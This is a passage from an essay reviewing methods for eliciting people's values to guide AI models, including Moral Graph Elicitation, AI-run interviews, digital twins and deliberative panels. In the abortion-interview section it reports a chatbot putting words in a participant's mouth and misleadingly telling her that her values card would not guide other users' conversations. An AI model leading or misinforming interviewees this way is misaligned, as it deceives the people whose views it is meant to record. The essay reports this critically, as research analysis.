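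When most participants agreed about a move, it became an arrow in the "moral graph", from the less wise card to the wiser one, labelled with its context. The finished graph had 100 arrows. To find the leading values in each context, the researchers used PageRank, the algorithm that Google originally used to rank web pages. In its standard form, the score of a card $v$ is

$$PR(v) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{u \to v} \frac{PR(u)}{L(u)}$$

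where $N$ is the number of cards, the sum covers every card $u$ with an arrow to $v$, and $L(u)$ is the number of arrows leaving $u$. The constant $d$ is usually 0.85, and a card with no outgoing arrows shares its score equally among all the cards.

Suppose participants judge card A wiser than card B, and card D wiser than card A. A and D have each won one comparison, so a count of wins would rank them equally. PageRank scores B at about 0.18, A at 0.34 and D at 0.47, because D beat a card that had itself beaten another. This ranking makes sense only if wisdom is transitive, so that D is also wiser than B. Klingefjord and colleagues think their data support transitivity over a single step and say longer chains need more research.

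The researchers found only one small cycle, in which the arrows led back to where they started, and left it out of the ranking. That is surprisingly orderly for a graph that covers abortion. However, GPT-4 chose which moves to write about and presented each one as a gain in wisdom, so some of the order may have come from the model. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people, but they didn't measure how much. A simple test would be to give half the participants the same pair of cards with a story that goes in the opposite direction.

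### What participants thought of it

Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% had gained respect for the other participants. People who began with an ideological statement were as satisfied with their cards as anyone else.

After the graph was finished, participants saw their own value beside two neighbouring values, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. Of the participants, 89% thought their value's position was fair. An appendix gives the same percentage for a much stronger claim, that people whose values had lost endorsed the winning value over their own, but it cites the section that reports the fairness result. People can think a result is fair without changing their minds, so only the fairness claim is safe to use.

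When participants chose from a mixture of cards, they picked cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the times they saw them, and cards from other scenarios 38.3% of the times they saw those. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards generalize to new situations. But a card that fits a question about rioters' weapons as well as one about abortion may be vague, a problem the cards were meant to avoid. The software had also selected the cards for similarity to the participant's own value, which makes the similar rates less surprising.

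They also hoped the graph would identify expertise without anyone appointing experts. In 60 conversations, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in about 13 of them (22%). As more judgements came in, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This example is promising, but it concerns one value on one topic.

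None of these results concern a model's behaviour, because the researchers had not yet trained one on the graph.

### Leading and listening in the abortion interview

The paper's appendix contains a full transcript of one interview. The researchers' software had rated the participant's first answer the most ideological on the abortion question. She called abortion murder and said that ChatGPT should tell the girl to do what Jesus would want.

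The chatbot began by asking for a personal experience, without arguing. The respondent answered with a commandment. It then asked for a difficult decision that her faith had guided, and she wrote that she had once thought she was pregnant, when she was in college and already a Christian, and that she would have had an abortion. A questionnaire would have recorded her as a firm opponent of abortion and missed that she had once been in much the same position as the girl.

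From then on, the chatbot led her more. It suggested that she had been torn between her situation and her faith, though she hadn't said so. When she wrote that she had been scared and had not fully considered the outcome of her actions, the chatbot summarized this regret as a habit of reflecting on the full outcomes when she makes decisions. It then asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values, and she said yes to both in almost the same words.

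The card, called "Religious Adherence", listed feelings of loyalty and blessing, neither of which she had mentioned, and left out her fear and her concern for how others would feel. It was closer to the slogan she had started with than to the story she had told. The merging step may explain this, since the card could have been written for somebody else.

She objected that the card should apply only to Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their religion would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with all users. This was misleading, because the project's purpose was to combine people's values into a shared target for a model. When she refused the card again, the chatbot asked her to think only of her own conversations with ChatGPT. She answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot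 thanked her for submitting her value, although the card had not changed.

Klingefjord and colleagues present this conversation as a success at getting beneath ideology. The second request for a story did work, where many human interviewers would have given up or started arguing. But her clearest statement about what ChatGPT should do was the condition she insisted on three times, and that condition was inconvenient for a shared graph. One transcript can't show how often this happened, but it does show that a participant can count among the 97% while still disagreeing with her card.

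### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), whose authors include all three creators of the method, treats values cards as one example of a "thick model of value". Such a model has enough structure to separate values from things like fads, addictions and slogans, and to support reasoning about values. The paper compares that structure to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but not what they can talk about.

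It describes four kinds of constraint. A model can restrict what form a value takes, as the cards do. It can require a connection to real life, for instance that the value came from a moral situation someone faced. It can check whether a consideration holds up across many people and circumstances, as honesty tends to. Or it can accept a new value only if the value improves on an earlier one, which is the idea behind the judgements of wisdom.

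Requiring a connection to real life would have helped in the abortion interview. If each card had to fit the one episode the participant described, "Religious Adherence" would not have qualified, because her faith had not guided what she meant to do in that episode.

An assistant might learn that a user who talks about healthy living wants to enjoy being active and cares little about perfect blood tests. The paper also extends the approach to social norms, to AI agents that negotiate with one another, and to markets and governments. Most of this is still theory, as the paper acknowledges.

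One of the paper's criticisms of ordinary text is that, after a long conversation with a model, it is hard to tell which preferences a user would have reported unprompted and which the model suggested and the user accepted. This criticism also applies to the paper's own leading example. The paper proposes structure as the remedy, but a grammar constrains the form of an answer without showing whether the user or the model thought of it.

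### Does the interview reveal a value or create one?

In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling more than we can know* that people have little access to the causes of their own behaviour. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason. On this view, people explain their own behaviour much as an onlooker would, by working out plausible causes for it. Psychologists call it confabulation when people sincerely give reasons that weren't the real ones.

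Moral opinions are vulnerable too. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. A concealed slip of paper then reversed the wording of two of the statements. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to agree that they should be permitted to. When the researchers asked participants to explain their ratings, 69% missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original opinion at least once. Participants missed almost a third of the reversals even when their ratings were at the ends of the scale.

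Explaining a choice may also change what a person wants. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, cite findings that people who are given the option they rejected, and don't notice the switch, come to like it more within seconds. An interviewer who suggests to the son a flattering reason for staying in his chair might give him a value he didn't have before.

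These experiments cast more doubt on some parts of an interview than on others. Hall and colleagues asked people to defend a number on a page, while a person telling a story can draw on memories of who was there and what happened, some of which others could confirm. Approving a values card is much more like the experiment, because participants are shown a text presented as their own view and asked whether it fits. The fact that 95% of participants accepted a merged card is therefore weak evidence that the merging was accurate.

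Newer research gives a more favourable picture of self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that varied on nine attributes, such as size or quality of plot. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best explained each person's choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films, where 1 would be a perfect match. Observers who saw all the same choices and were paid for accuracy did worse, which suggests that participants' reports drew on more than an onlooker could infer from their choices.

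The son's situation is harder than that of the participants in Morris and colleagues' study, who were given a list of the attributes, had been told beforehand to notice how they were choosing, and were questioned soon afterwards. In the studies of homes, about half relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, although the correlations stayed high when these participants were excluded. The study is good evidence against the view that people generally don't know their own motives. But accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate, so an interviewer has no easy way to tell whose account to trust.

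A defender of Moral Graph Elicitation can reply that this matters little, because a model needs guidance that people stand by, not a history of their motives. Klingefjord and colleagues want the people affected by a model to recognize and endorse the values behind it, and they think a change in values can be progress. Suppose the son stayed in his chair out of laziness but, on reflection, embraces the idea that his mother should remain the cook. An assistant that followed this idea would treat her well, whatever his original motive was.

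This is a reasonable defence of using the method in alignment, but it means giving up the claim to have found a tacit value. A tacit value is one that a person already acts on, and the son's value would have begun in the interview. The card would then be poor evidence of what he did on earlier Sundays, and researchers would need to test its predictions about later ones against his behaviour.

The reply also makes the interviewer partly responsible for the result. If GPT-4 suggests the words and the participant accepts them, the value may have come from the text GPT-4 was trained on, the source that elicitation was supposed to supplement. People also endorse flattering descriptions more readily than unflattering ones. The son agreed at once with the anthropologist's account of his restraint, but he would surely have resisted his mother's view that he was lazy. Values cards contain only things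 that people want to honour or cherish, so high approval is unsurprising.

Participants' endorsement of their cards would be stronger evidence if researchers could show that people sometimes decline to endorse a card. Researchers could give some participants a card from an interview with someone who holds a different value, and see how many accept it. They could also wait a week, have a second interviewer who hasn't seen the first card produce another from the same episode, and ask the participant to choose between the two cards.

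## AI interviewers and what interviews add to prediction

A skilled interviewer can hold only a few long conversations a day, so studies based on long interviews used to be small. Language models have largely removed that limit. GPT-4 interviewed 500 people to produce the values cards, and later systems have interviewed tens of thousands. Researchers have also begun to test whether the transcripts help a model predict what people will say or do, which is a stricter test than asking participants whether they felt well represented.

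### How an AI interviewer works

The simplest AI interviewer is a chatbot with a long list of instructions. Systems built for research often divide the job into parts. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source example. The researcher writes a guide containing the main questions, their order and some sample follow-ups. Several language-model components then use the guide to conduct the interview, each with its own narrow task.

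Before each main question, a classifier checks the transcript for whether the person has already addressed it. If so, another component rewords the question to fit what the person has said. Otherwise the system can ask it word for word, which makes answers comparable between people. A third component then writes a follow-up, using the transcript, the guide and the sample follow-ups. After each reply, other classifiers check whether the person has refused to answer or has been asked enough follow-ups. If either is true, the system moves on.

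These yes-or-no decisions can lose a tacit value. Suppose the guide asks the son about his last meal at his mother's and then about who does what in the kitchen. He answers the first question with "Mum made soup and I carried the pot." A classifier could reasonably treat the second question as answered, although the interviewer still needs to learn about the work he left alone. The limit on follow-ups can also lose a value. In the invented interview, it took three follow-ups before the son separated jobs that are heavy for anybody from jobs that would make his mother look old, so a system that allowed only two would have missed the distinction.

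Other designs leave more to the model. One is Anthropic Interviewer, a tool from the company that develops Claude. Claude drafts an interview guide from the researchers' goals, which the researchers then revise. Claude conducts the interviews, choosing follow-up questions as it goes. Finally, it helps the researchers sort the transcripts into themes and find quotations.

### Eighty thousand interviews in a week

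Anthropic (2025) first tried the tool on 1,250 professionals, asking about AI in their work. It then invited Claude users to take part during one week in December 2025. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports the results of 80,508 interviews in 70 languages with people in 159 countries.

The interviewer asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step in that direction, and what worried them. Claude then sorted the answers, assigning each person one main wish but recording every worry they mentioned. The most common wish, at 18.8%, was "professional excellence", meaning that AI would handle routine tasks and leave people the more demanding work. Personal transformation followed at 13.7%, life management at 13.5% and free time at 11.1%.

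The most useful finding for elicitation is that a follow-up question drew a different kind of answer from some people. Many began by talking about productivity, and the interviewer asked what achieving it would make possible for them, as in laddering. An office worker in Colombia then said that AI had let them "cook with my mother instead of finishing tasks". People don't need to mention such things when they ask a chatbot to draft an email, so ordinary chat records would omit them.

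The same question also makes some answers easier to give than others. People asked what they would do with a free evening will more readily mention their family than television, and nobody checked how participants spent their evenings. The percentages depend, too, on how Claude classified people who gave two answers. A person who wants to automate emails to get home earlier could be counted under professional excellence or free time.

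Everyone in the sample already used Claude and had volunteered to talk about AI. According to Anthropic's rounded regional counts, about 38,000 of them, nearly half, were in North America or Western Europe, and only about 2,000 were in sub-Saharan Africa. The AI interviewer also asked about hopes before concerns, which Anthropic acknowledges may have led people to dwell on the positive. The study is good evidence of what Claude users say they hope for from AI, but not of what people in general care about.

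Anthropic believes its interview study is the largest qualitative study ever conducted. The largest earlier ones it found were the USC Shoah Foundation's archive of testimony and the World Bank's Voices of the Poor, with about 60,000 participants each. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* cautions that those projects went much deeper. That seems right, since Anthropic advertised its interview as taking 10 to 15 minutes.

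The earlier test on professionals gives another reason for caution. In that test, 65% of participants said that AI mainly helped them do their tasks, and 35% said that it mainly did the tasks for them. In Anthropic's separate analysis of conversations with Claude, the figures were 47% and 49%. The difference doesn't prove that anyone misdescribed their work, because the two analyses covered different people, and one counted people while the other counted tasks. But people may well describe their work as they would like it to be, and an interviewer who never sees them working can't tell whether they are doing so.

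### AI and human interviewers with the same guide

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment at the University of Copenhagen that randomly assigned 41 students to typed interviews with either an AI or one of two people who had some training but were not experts. All the interviews used the same chat window and interview guide, and the students knew whether their interviewer was an AI or a person. The questions were about one time the student had needed help and got it, and another when the student had needed help but not asked for it. The 40-participant pilot in the AInterviewer paper is an earlier analysis of the same experiment, so the two papers provide one piece of evidence.

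The AI interviews produced about 65% more text from participants than the human interviews, an average of 3,244 characters compared with 1,968, although the median interview lasted about 28 minutes in both cases. The AI asked more questions, an average of 31 compared with 14, because it took 3 seconds to write each one, while the human interviewers took 39. Individual answers were about a third longer with a human interviewer, but this difference could easily be due to chance in a sample this small.

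Much of the AI's advantage comes from the setting. A human interviewer doesn't take 39 seconds to ask a question aloud. The number of questions also depended on how many follow-ups the researchers allowed, and seven of the 20 AI interviews reached the maximum. More text isn't necessarily more informative. The son's most revealing remark, that finding the knife would be "like I'm saying she can't find things in her own kitchen", is shorter than the average answer in both groups.

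Two coders rated how specific a sample of the answers was, from 1 for very vague to 5 for comprehensive detail. Answers averaged 3.6 with the AI and 3.8 with the human interviewers. Guven and colleagues found no significant difference, but the interval around their estimate runs from an AI advantage of 0.36 points to a human advantage of 0.71. A loss of 0.71 points would be serious on a five-point scale, and the experiment can't rule it out, so it doesn't show that the two kinds of interviewer are equally good.

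The AI was a small model with about 7 billion parameters, which the researchers ran on their own server. On the first day it repeated questions and once wrote long passages unrelated to the interview, so the researchers discarded that day's four AI interviews and revised the system. A current large model would probably write better follow-ups. The human interviewers were two research assistants typing next door, and an expert interviewing in the same room would probably have done better.

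### Typing and talking

Speaking is easier than typing, but some people don't want to talk to a machine. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,039 people in Germany to a spoken interview about migration policy, a typed one, or a choice of the two. Most of those given the choice typed. The final analysis covers 571 people, because the researchers couldn't match interviews to survey records for about a quarter of the participants and others gave up, especially those assigned to speak.

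Participants who spoke their answers averaged 609 words and those who typed averaged 300, in roughly ten minutes. Typed answers became shorter after about the tenth exchange, which suggests people were getting tired. Participants who finished found the interview more engaging than a standard survey and thought it captured their views better, but many said they would prefer the survey next time, particularly those who had typed.

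The transcripts showed differences that a survey scale missed, which supports the case for open questions. Supporters of two German parties, the SPD and the FDP, gave fairly similar average ratings on whether to make immigration easier or harder. But social cohesion accounted for 19% of what SPD supporters talked about, compared with 9% for FDP supporters.

However, the interviews consisted mostly of opinions. Claims and evaluations made up 51% to 58% of the statements in every party group, and anecdotes only 9% to 11%. The interviewer opened with a broad question about migration instead of asking about something that had happened to the person. An AI interviewer with excellent follow-ups will still collect mostly opinions if its interview guide is written to elicit them.

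Tests before the main study exposed two further problems. Some people said the voice system interrupted while they were still thinking, so the researchers adjusted its timing. Such interruptions are a serious problem when eliciting tacit values, because people pause before trying to describe something they have never put into words. The researchers also tried replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5, using the same instructions, but returned to GPT-4o because GPT-5 strayed off topic and asked too many follow-up questions. A more capable model isn't necessarily a better interviewer, and switching models partway through a study could produce differences that look like changes in people's views.

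### Predicting answers from a two-hour interview

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how much an interview helps a model predict one particular person. The current version, from late 2026, reruns the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, and its figures replace those from 2024.

In the summer of 2024, an AI with a synthetic voice interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It followed the guide of the American Voices Project, a large interview study covering people's life stories and views on society. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and a personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how much of a sum to share with someone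 else. About two weeks later, participants repeated everything except the interview.

The researchers gave Claude information about each person and asked it to answer as that person would. The information was the person's demographics (such as age, race and party), their interview transcript, their other survey answers, or both the transcript and those answers. It never included the answers Claude had to predict.

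| Information given to the model | Survey answers predicted correctly | Correlation with personality scores | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

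The bottom row is test-retest agreement, which measures how often people give the same answer when asked again. It is a helpful benchmark because nobody should expect a model to predict answers perfectly when the people themselves vary. But it isn't a ceiling. Suppose a woman answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" nine times in ten, at random. On two occasions she will agree with herself with probability

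$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

A model that always predicted "yes" would be right 90% of the time, so a good predictor can score higher than test-retest agreement.

Dividing a model's accuracy by the retest figure can also make weak predictions look strong. The combination of interview and survey was 72.8% accurate, which is 92% of the retest figure of 79.5%. Always guessing the most common answer in the sample was 59.3% accurate, which would score 75% on the same measure even though it uses no information about the person. Demographics improved on this baseline by only about one point.

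The gains from interviews and surveys are much larger than that, and they seem reliable. The interview's incremental validity, or what it adds to evidence the researcher already has, was about nine points over demographics and 3.5 points over the survey. On its own, the survey did as well as the interview and took less time, with a median of 55 minutes for all the survey parts together. But the survey had an advantage, because the researchers used some survey answers to predict others. Interviews were better at predicting answers about background, work, religion and well-being, while surveys were better at predicting attitudes.

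Much of the interview was unnecessary for prediction. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they replaced the transcripts with bullet points that kept the facts but not the person's way of speaking, accuracy was 68.7%. The predictions evidently relied much more on facts about people's lives than on how people described them.

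Several of the researchers have founded, or own shares in, companies that sell simulations of people. They collected the data and did the first analyses before those companies existed, but revised the paper afterwards. Their preregistration, the plan they filed in advance, covered the interview comparison but not the survey or combined conditions.

### Why the survey results say little about tacit values

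A survey question can only measure a value that people can state. For instance, the General Social Survey has asked whether it is a good idea for older people to share a home with their grown children. A two-hour interview with the son would probably help a model predict his answer, but it might still not reveal that he shouldn't pick up the knife.

Interviews can also raise prediction accuracy without revealing tacit values. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. For the rest, they estimate that the transcripts contained the answers to about one in ten and enough information to infer about four in ten. In one of their examples, a full-time student never says whether she has a supervisor. A model can reasonably guess that she has no job, and therefore no supervisor, without learning anything about her values.

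Neither interviews nor surveys improved prediction in the games, which come closer to testing what people act on. The average error was slightly higher with either than with demographics alone, though the differences could be due to chance. Simply predicting the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.90, so the model failed to predict behavior that was stable.

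The interviews may have contained information about how people behave that Claude failed to use. Its simulated players stayed too close to the choices that earned the most money, even when it had richer information. Training another model on other participants' choices didn't settle the question, because that model predicted the same choice for nearly everyone. The games also cover a narrow range of behaviour, so how someone divides money in an anonymous game might not show how they act in everyday life.

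A better test for tacit values would use the interview to predict what the person does in situations they care about but haven't discussed. If a model predicted from an interview with the son about the knife that he would open a stiff jar for his mother but wouldn't correct her seasoning, and the prediction was right, the interview would have revealed something he acts on.

### Digital twins and the value of follow-up questions

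A digital twin is a model's simulation of a particular person, which companies hope to question in that person's place. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raises two objections to Park and colleagues' study. The study's interviews covered many of the same areas of life as the survey, which could make the prediction too easy. It also had no comparison group that answered fixed questions without follow-ups, so it can't show whether the conversation itself helped.

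Deng and colleagues ran that comparison by asking American homeowners about windows and doors. They randomly assigned people to an AI interviewer (139 people) or to fixed questions answered aloud (154). Professional interviewers spoke to a separate group of 24. The researchers then built twins of people in the first two groups and used the twins to predict how those people would rate advertisements and rank marketing claims that hadn't come up in the interviews.

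The follow-ups produced more material. People spoke for 8.1 minutes with the AI, compared with 4.3 minutes with the fixed questions, and covered more of the planned themes. But the twins predicted about equally well. On a measure where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means opposite ends of the scale, twins from AI interviews scored 0.743 and twins from fixed questions scored 0.742. On the ranking task, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 a complete reversal, the scores were 0.345 and 0.344.

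Even having an interview at all helped only modestly. Twins given only demographics scored 0.731 and 0.726 on the ratings. The fuller twins were also given questionnaires about traits such as price-consciousness, which may explain some of their small advantage.

This result is a reason not to treat rich transcripts as accurate portraits, but it may not apply to every kind of interview. Few people have a tacit value at stake in a window advertisement. The twins also ran on a small, inexpensive model, and a better one might have made better use of the follow-ups. In a more promising secondary finding, telling a twin how the person it modeled had reacted to one advertisement improved its predictions of ratings for another. Evidence of a person's reaction in a similar situation therefore seems worth having alongside the interview.

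### What an interview costs

Deng and colleagues report that a half-hour AI interview cost $33.33, made up of $10 for the participant, $3.33 for recruitment and $20 for the interviewing platform. A half-hour with a professional interviewer cost about $163, including the interviewer's $150 fee. Because some participants did not turn up, the researchers completed only 24 of the 30 human-led interviews they had planned.

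At $300 an hour, interviewing Park and colleagues' 1,052 participants for two hours each would have cost about $631,000 in interviewers' fees. The researchers paid participants $60 each for the interview and the first round of surveys and games, about $63,000 in total. Trained research assistants would have charged far less than professional market researchers, but the interviews would still have taken them over 2,000 hours.

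Deng and colleagues counted the distinct customer needs that each method uncovered for about $5,000. The AI interviews produced 238, the fixed questions 188 and the human interviews 109. Twenty-four AI interviews found about as many needs as the 24 human interviews, so the AI's advantage over the professional interviewers came from its lower price.

These counts may overstate the number of distinct needs, because the list includes "Desire for a cost-effective solution for window replacement" and "Cost-efficient window and door replacements" as separate entries. A method that gets people to talk longer will collect more of these near-duplicates. The cost of the fixed questions also included the full $20 platform fee, although they needed no AI interviewer. If an ordinary survey tool could have recorded the answers for almost nothing, each need would have cost about $11 with fixed questions,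 compared with $19 with the AI.

AI interviewers cost less, but they don't reduce the cost of recruiting people like the mother. In Park and colleagues' sample, 2.3% of participants had not finished high school, compared with a target of 10.6%, and everyone took part online in English.

### What people tell a machine

People might be franker with an AI interviewer because it can't be shocked. In Anthropic's large study, some users said they valued Claude because it didn't judge them. A student in India mentioned being able to ask it any questions at 2 am, "including the dumb ones". But these users had already chosen to confide in Claude, and they were describing everyday use, not research interviews.

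In the Copenhagen experiment, five of the 20 students with an AI interviewer used a button to skip questions, 22 times in all, and none of the 21 with a human interviewer did. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may feel less rude, that students may have treated the AI interview more like a survey, or that its constant follow-ups became tedious. Making it easy to skip questions is good for participants, who shouldn't have to answer out of politeness. But researchers could lose the answers they most need, since a question about something a person has never put into words is easy to skip.

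Deng and colleagues found that people speaking with a professional interviewer sounded more positive, energetic and assertive than those speaking with the AI, who sounded much like people answering fixed questions alone. The groups weren't randomly assigned, and the people in the human-led group had made an appointment for a live call, so they may have been keener from the start. A lively voice also doesn't prove that someone is being honest. The son might chat cheerfully with a person but admit only to a machine that his mother's slowness annoys him.

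He might also reasonably ask who will read the transcript. The Copenhagen researchers kept their interviews on the university's server and did not publish them. Anthropic told participants that it might publish their answers with identifying details removed, but people who know the family might still recognize it from the answers, as they might from blurred video.

### Leading questions and the model's own assumptions

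The chatbot in the abortion interview attributed to the participant things they hadn't said. Newer systems partly guard against this by asking everyone the same main questions, and Wuttke and colleagues instructed their interviewer to stay neutral and avoid steering people towards an answer. But the model still writes the follow-up questions, and telling it to be neutral doesn't guarantee that they will be.

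Researchers can also bias an interviewer by telling it what they expect. In the test on professionals, Anthropic included hypotheses about each group in the instructions Claude used to plan the interviews. In the general sample, 69% of people mentioned that colleagues might look down on them for using AI. That figure would be much more striking if people raised the subject themselves than if the interviewer asked about it. Anthropic released the transcripts, so anyone can count how often the interviewer raised it first. A better test would be to withhold the hypotheses from a random half of the interviews and see whether the percentages change.

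In the study of 80,508 users, Claude conducted the interviews, sorted the answers and chose quotations, and people reviewed parts of the work. Mistakes at these stages may not cancel out. If Claude tends to assume that people who want to work faster really want time with their families, it may ask about family, interpret vague replies as being about family, and then choose quotations that support that interpretation. A large sample would not correct this bias, because Claude conducted every interview.

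Park and colleagues measured a related problem in their simulations by comparing Claude's answers for a person with the answers it gave when given no information about the person. With only demographics, the simulation matched the uninformed answers 75% of the time and the real person's answers 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, it matched the uninformed answers 64% of the time and the person's 73%. Evidence from people therefore moved the model's answers only partly away from its defaults for an American. The simulated people were also still too alike, with answers varying 87% as much as those of the real participants.

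An AI interviewer has a similar default picture of what people care about, learned mostly from text, and uses it to decide which remarks to follow up. If the son says "I just sat there", a model that interprets this as boredom will ask about boredom. Using a different model to sort the answers would catch some errors, but probably not those that both models learned from similar text. People who have cooked with an ageing parent might notice what the models missed, so it would make sense to have them read a random sample of transcripts and mark where they would have asked something else.

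## Deliberation in groups

Deliberative elicitation collects people's judgements after they have exchanged information and reasons with others. A neutral interviewer never contradicts anyone, so an assumption she shares with the interviewee can go unchallenged, whereas people in a group are more likely to disagree. Researchers have used deliberative elicitation, or parts of it, to write rules for chatbots, to choose principles for training a model, and to build a system that drafts statements a group can agree on.

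### What disagreement brings out

Suppose the son and his sister join a discussion about how a kitchen robot should help older people. The sister says the robot should do the chopping, because their mother is worn out by the time everyone eats. The son says, "You can't just take it off her." He has never had to defend this view before. When the others ask why not, he has to find a reason that makes sense to people who have never met his mother.

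Some judgements form only during discussion. The son hadn't noticed that his mother was tired, and the sister hadn't noticed that the mother minded losing the knife. After an hour of talking, they might agree that the robot should offer help once and then leave her alone. A survey couldn't have collected this judgement beforehand, because neither of them held it yet. It isn't a tacit value either, since nobody has acted on it. Researchers who record only the conclusion will lose the evidence of tacit values, which is in the quarrel that led to it.

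A group can bring out only the assumptions its members disagree about. For example, ten sons like this one would all leave the carrots alone, and none of them would mention why. A more varied group would bring out more assumptions, but people may be less willing to talk about their families in front of strangers who disapprove.

### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988 as a way to find out what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue. Organizers survey a random sample of the population and invite the respondents to a meeting, often over a weekend. Everyone receives a briefing document that advisers with opposing views have checked for balance. Participants discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators, and each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts. Participants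 don't have to agree on the issue itself, and at the end everyone privately answers the original survey again. The organizers may also survey people who didn't attend, to see how much opinion would have changed anyway.

A citizens' assembly usually takes longer and ends with recommendations. For Climate Assembly UK, which advised parliamentary committees in 2020 on reaching net zero emissions, organizers wrote to 30,000 households. About 1,700 people volunteered, and they selected 110 who together resembled the population in characteristics such as age, education and concern about climate change. Over six weekends, members heard from experts and campaigners, discussed the evidence at small tables with facilitators, and voted on recommendations.

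Neither format is designed to elicit tacit values. The official result is a change in survey answers or a list of recommendations, but people are most likely to reveal what they take for granted while arguing with each other at their tables.

### Arguing over a chatbot's answers

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) held moderated video discussions with 44 Americans about how a chatbot should behave. It ran eight sessions, two each for women and for Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. The researchers chose these groups partly because they have historically been marginalized in the United States.

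For each group, four experts on online abuse listed ways a chatbot might offend its members. A language model then wrote hundreds of exchanges on each theme, playing both the user and the chatbot. The researchers picked exchanges that were neither plainly acceptable nor plainly toxic, because those would give people something to argue about. Before each session, participants rated the exchanges for appropriateness and explained their ratings. They then discussed the exchanges for 90 minutes, with four to six people in each session, and rated each exchange again anonymously.

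In one exchange, a user from a rural part of Southeast Asia asks about a PhD scholarship. The chatbot says he probably qualifies. When he adds that he has been a software engineer for five years, it replies that he is "no longer considered underprivileged". A participant thought it should have said it couldn't tell and sent him to someone who could. As in the workshops that followed the misalignment diary, a bad answer led a participant to state an expectation they might never have thought to list.

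Two of the researchers turned such objections into rules. A complaint that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental. They kept every rule either had found and merged similar ones, leaving 38. Outside experts, not the participants, then checked whether the rules were faithful to what people had said.

Bergman and colleagues compared these rules with the ones developers had published for Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the category labels on the community rules, compared with 4% for Sparrow and none for the other two. Harmlessness accounted for 11% of the community labels and between 31% and 73% of the developers'. But the coding scheme explains part of this difference, so the two sets of rules may be more similar than they appear. The researchers labelled a community rule against racial or religious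 prejudice as impartiality, although their definition of harmlessness included avoiding harmful stereotypes.

The discussions are more convincing than the comparison. An African American participant called the chatbot's account of the digital divide "partly correct" because it left out that states "don't provide the same services to black schools". A rule telling a chatbot to give more context would leave out this example, which shows what kind of context was missing.

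Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the process was not fully deliberative, since participants didn't have to reach a joint view. The two sets of ratings could have shown how much discussion changed people's judgements, but the article's results cover only the rules. The researchers didn't train a model on the rules. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), which cites STELA as a precedent, involves communities in testing models rather than writing rules. Its healthcare benchmark, Samiksha, draws on community members for both the test material and the criteria.

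### Public votes as training principles

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on principles the public had chosen. They used Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. Participants can reply to a statement only by writing another one. This makes Polis much easier to run than a discussion, but participants can't ask one another what they mean.

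The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and geography. They started with 21 example statements of their own. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275.

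They kept the statements with the widest agreement, combined similar ones by hand and reworded each as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Constitutional AI requires this format. In that method, a model compares pairs of answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution, and developers train on its choices.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic was using for Claude. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also described what the model should do more often than what it should avoid.

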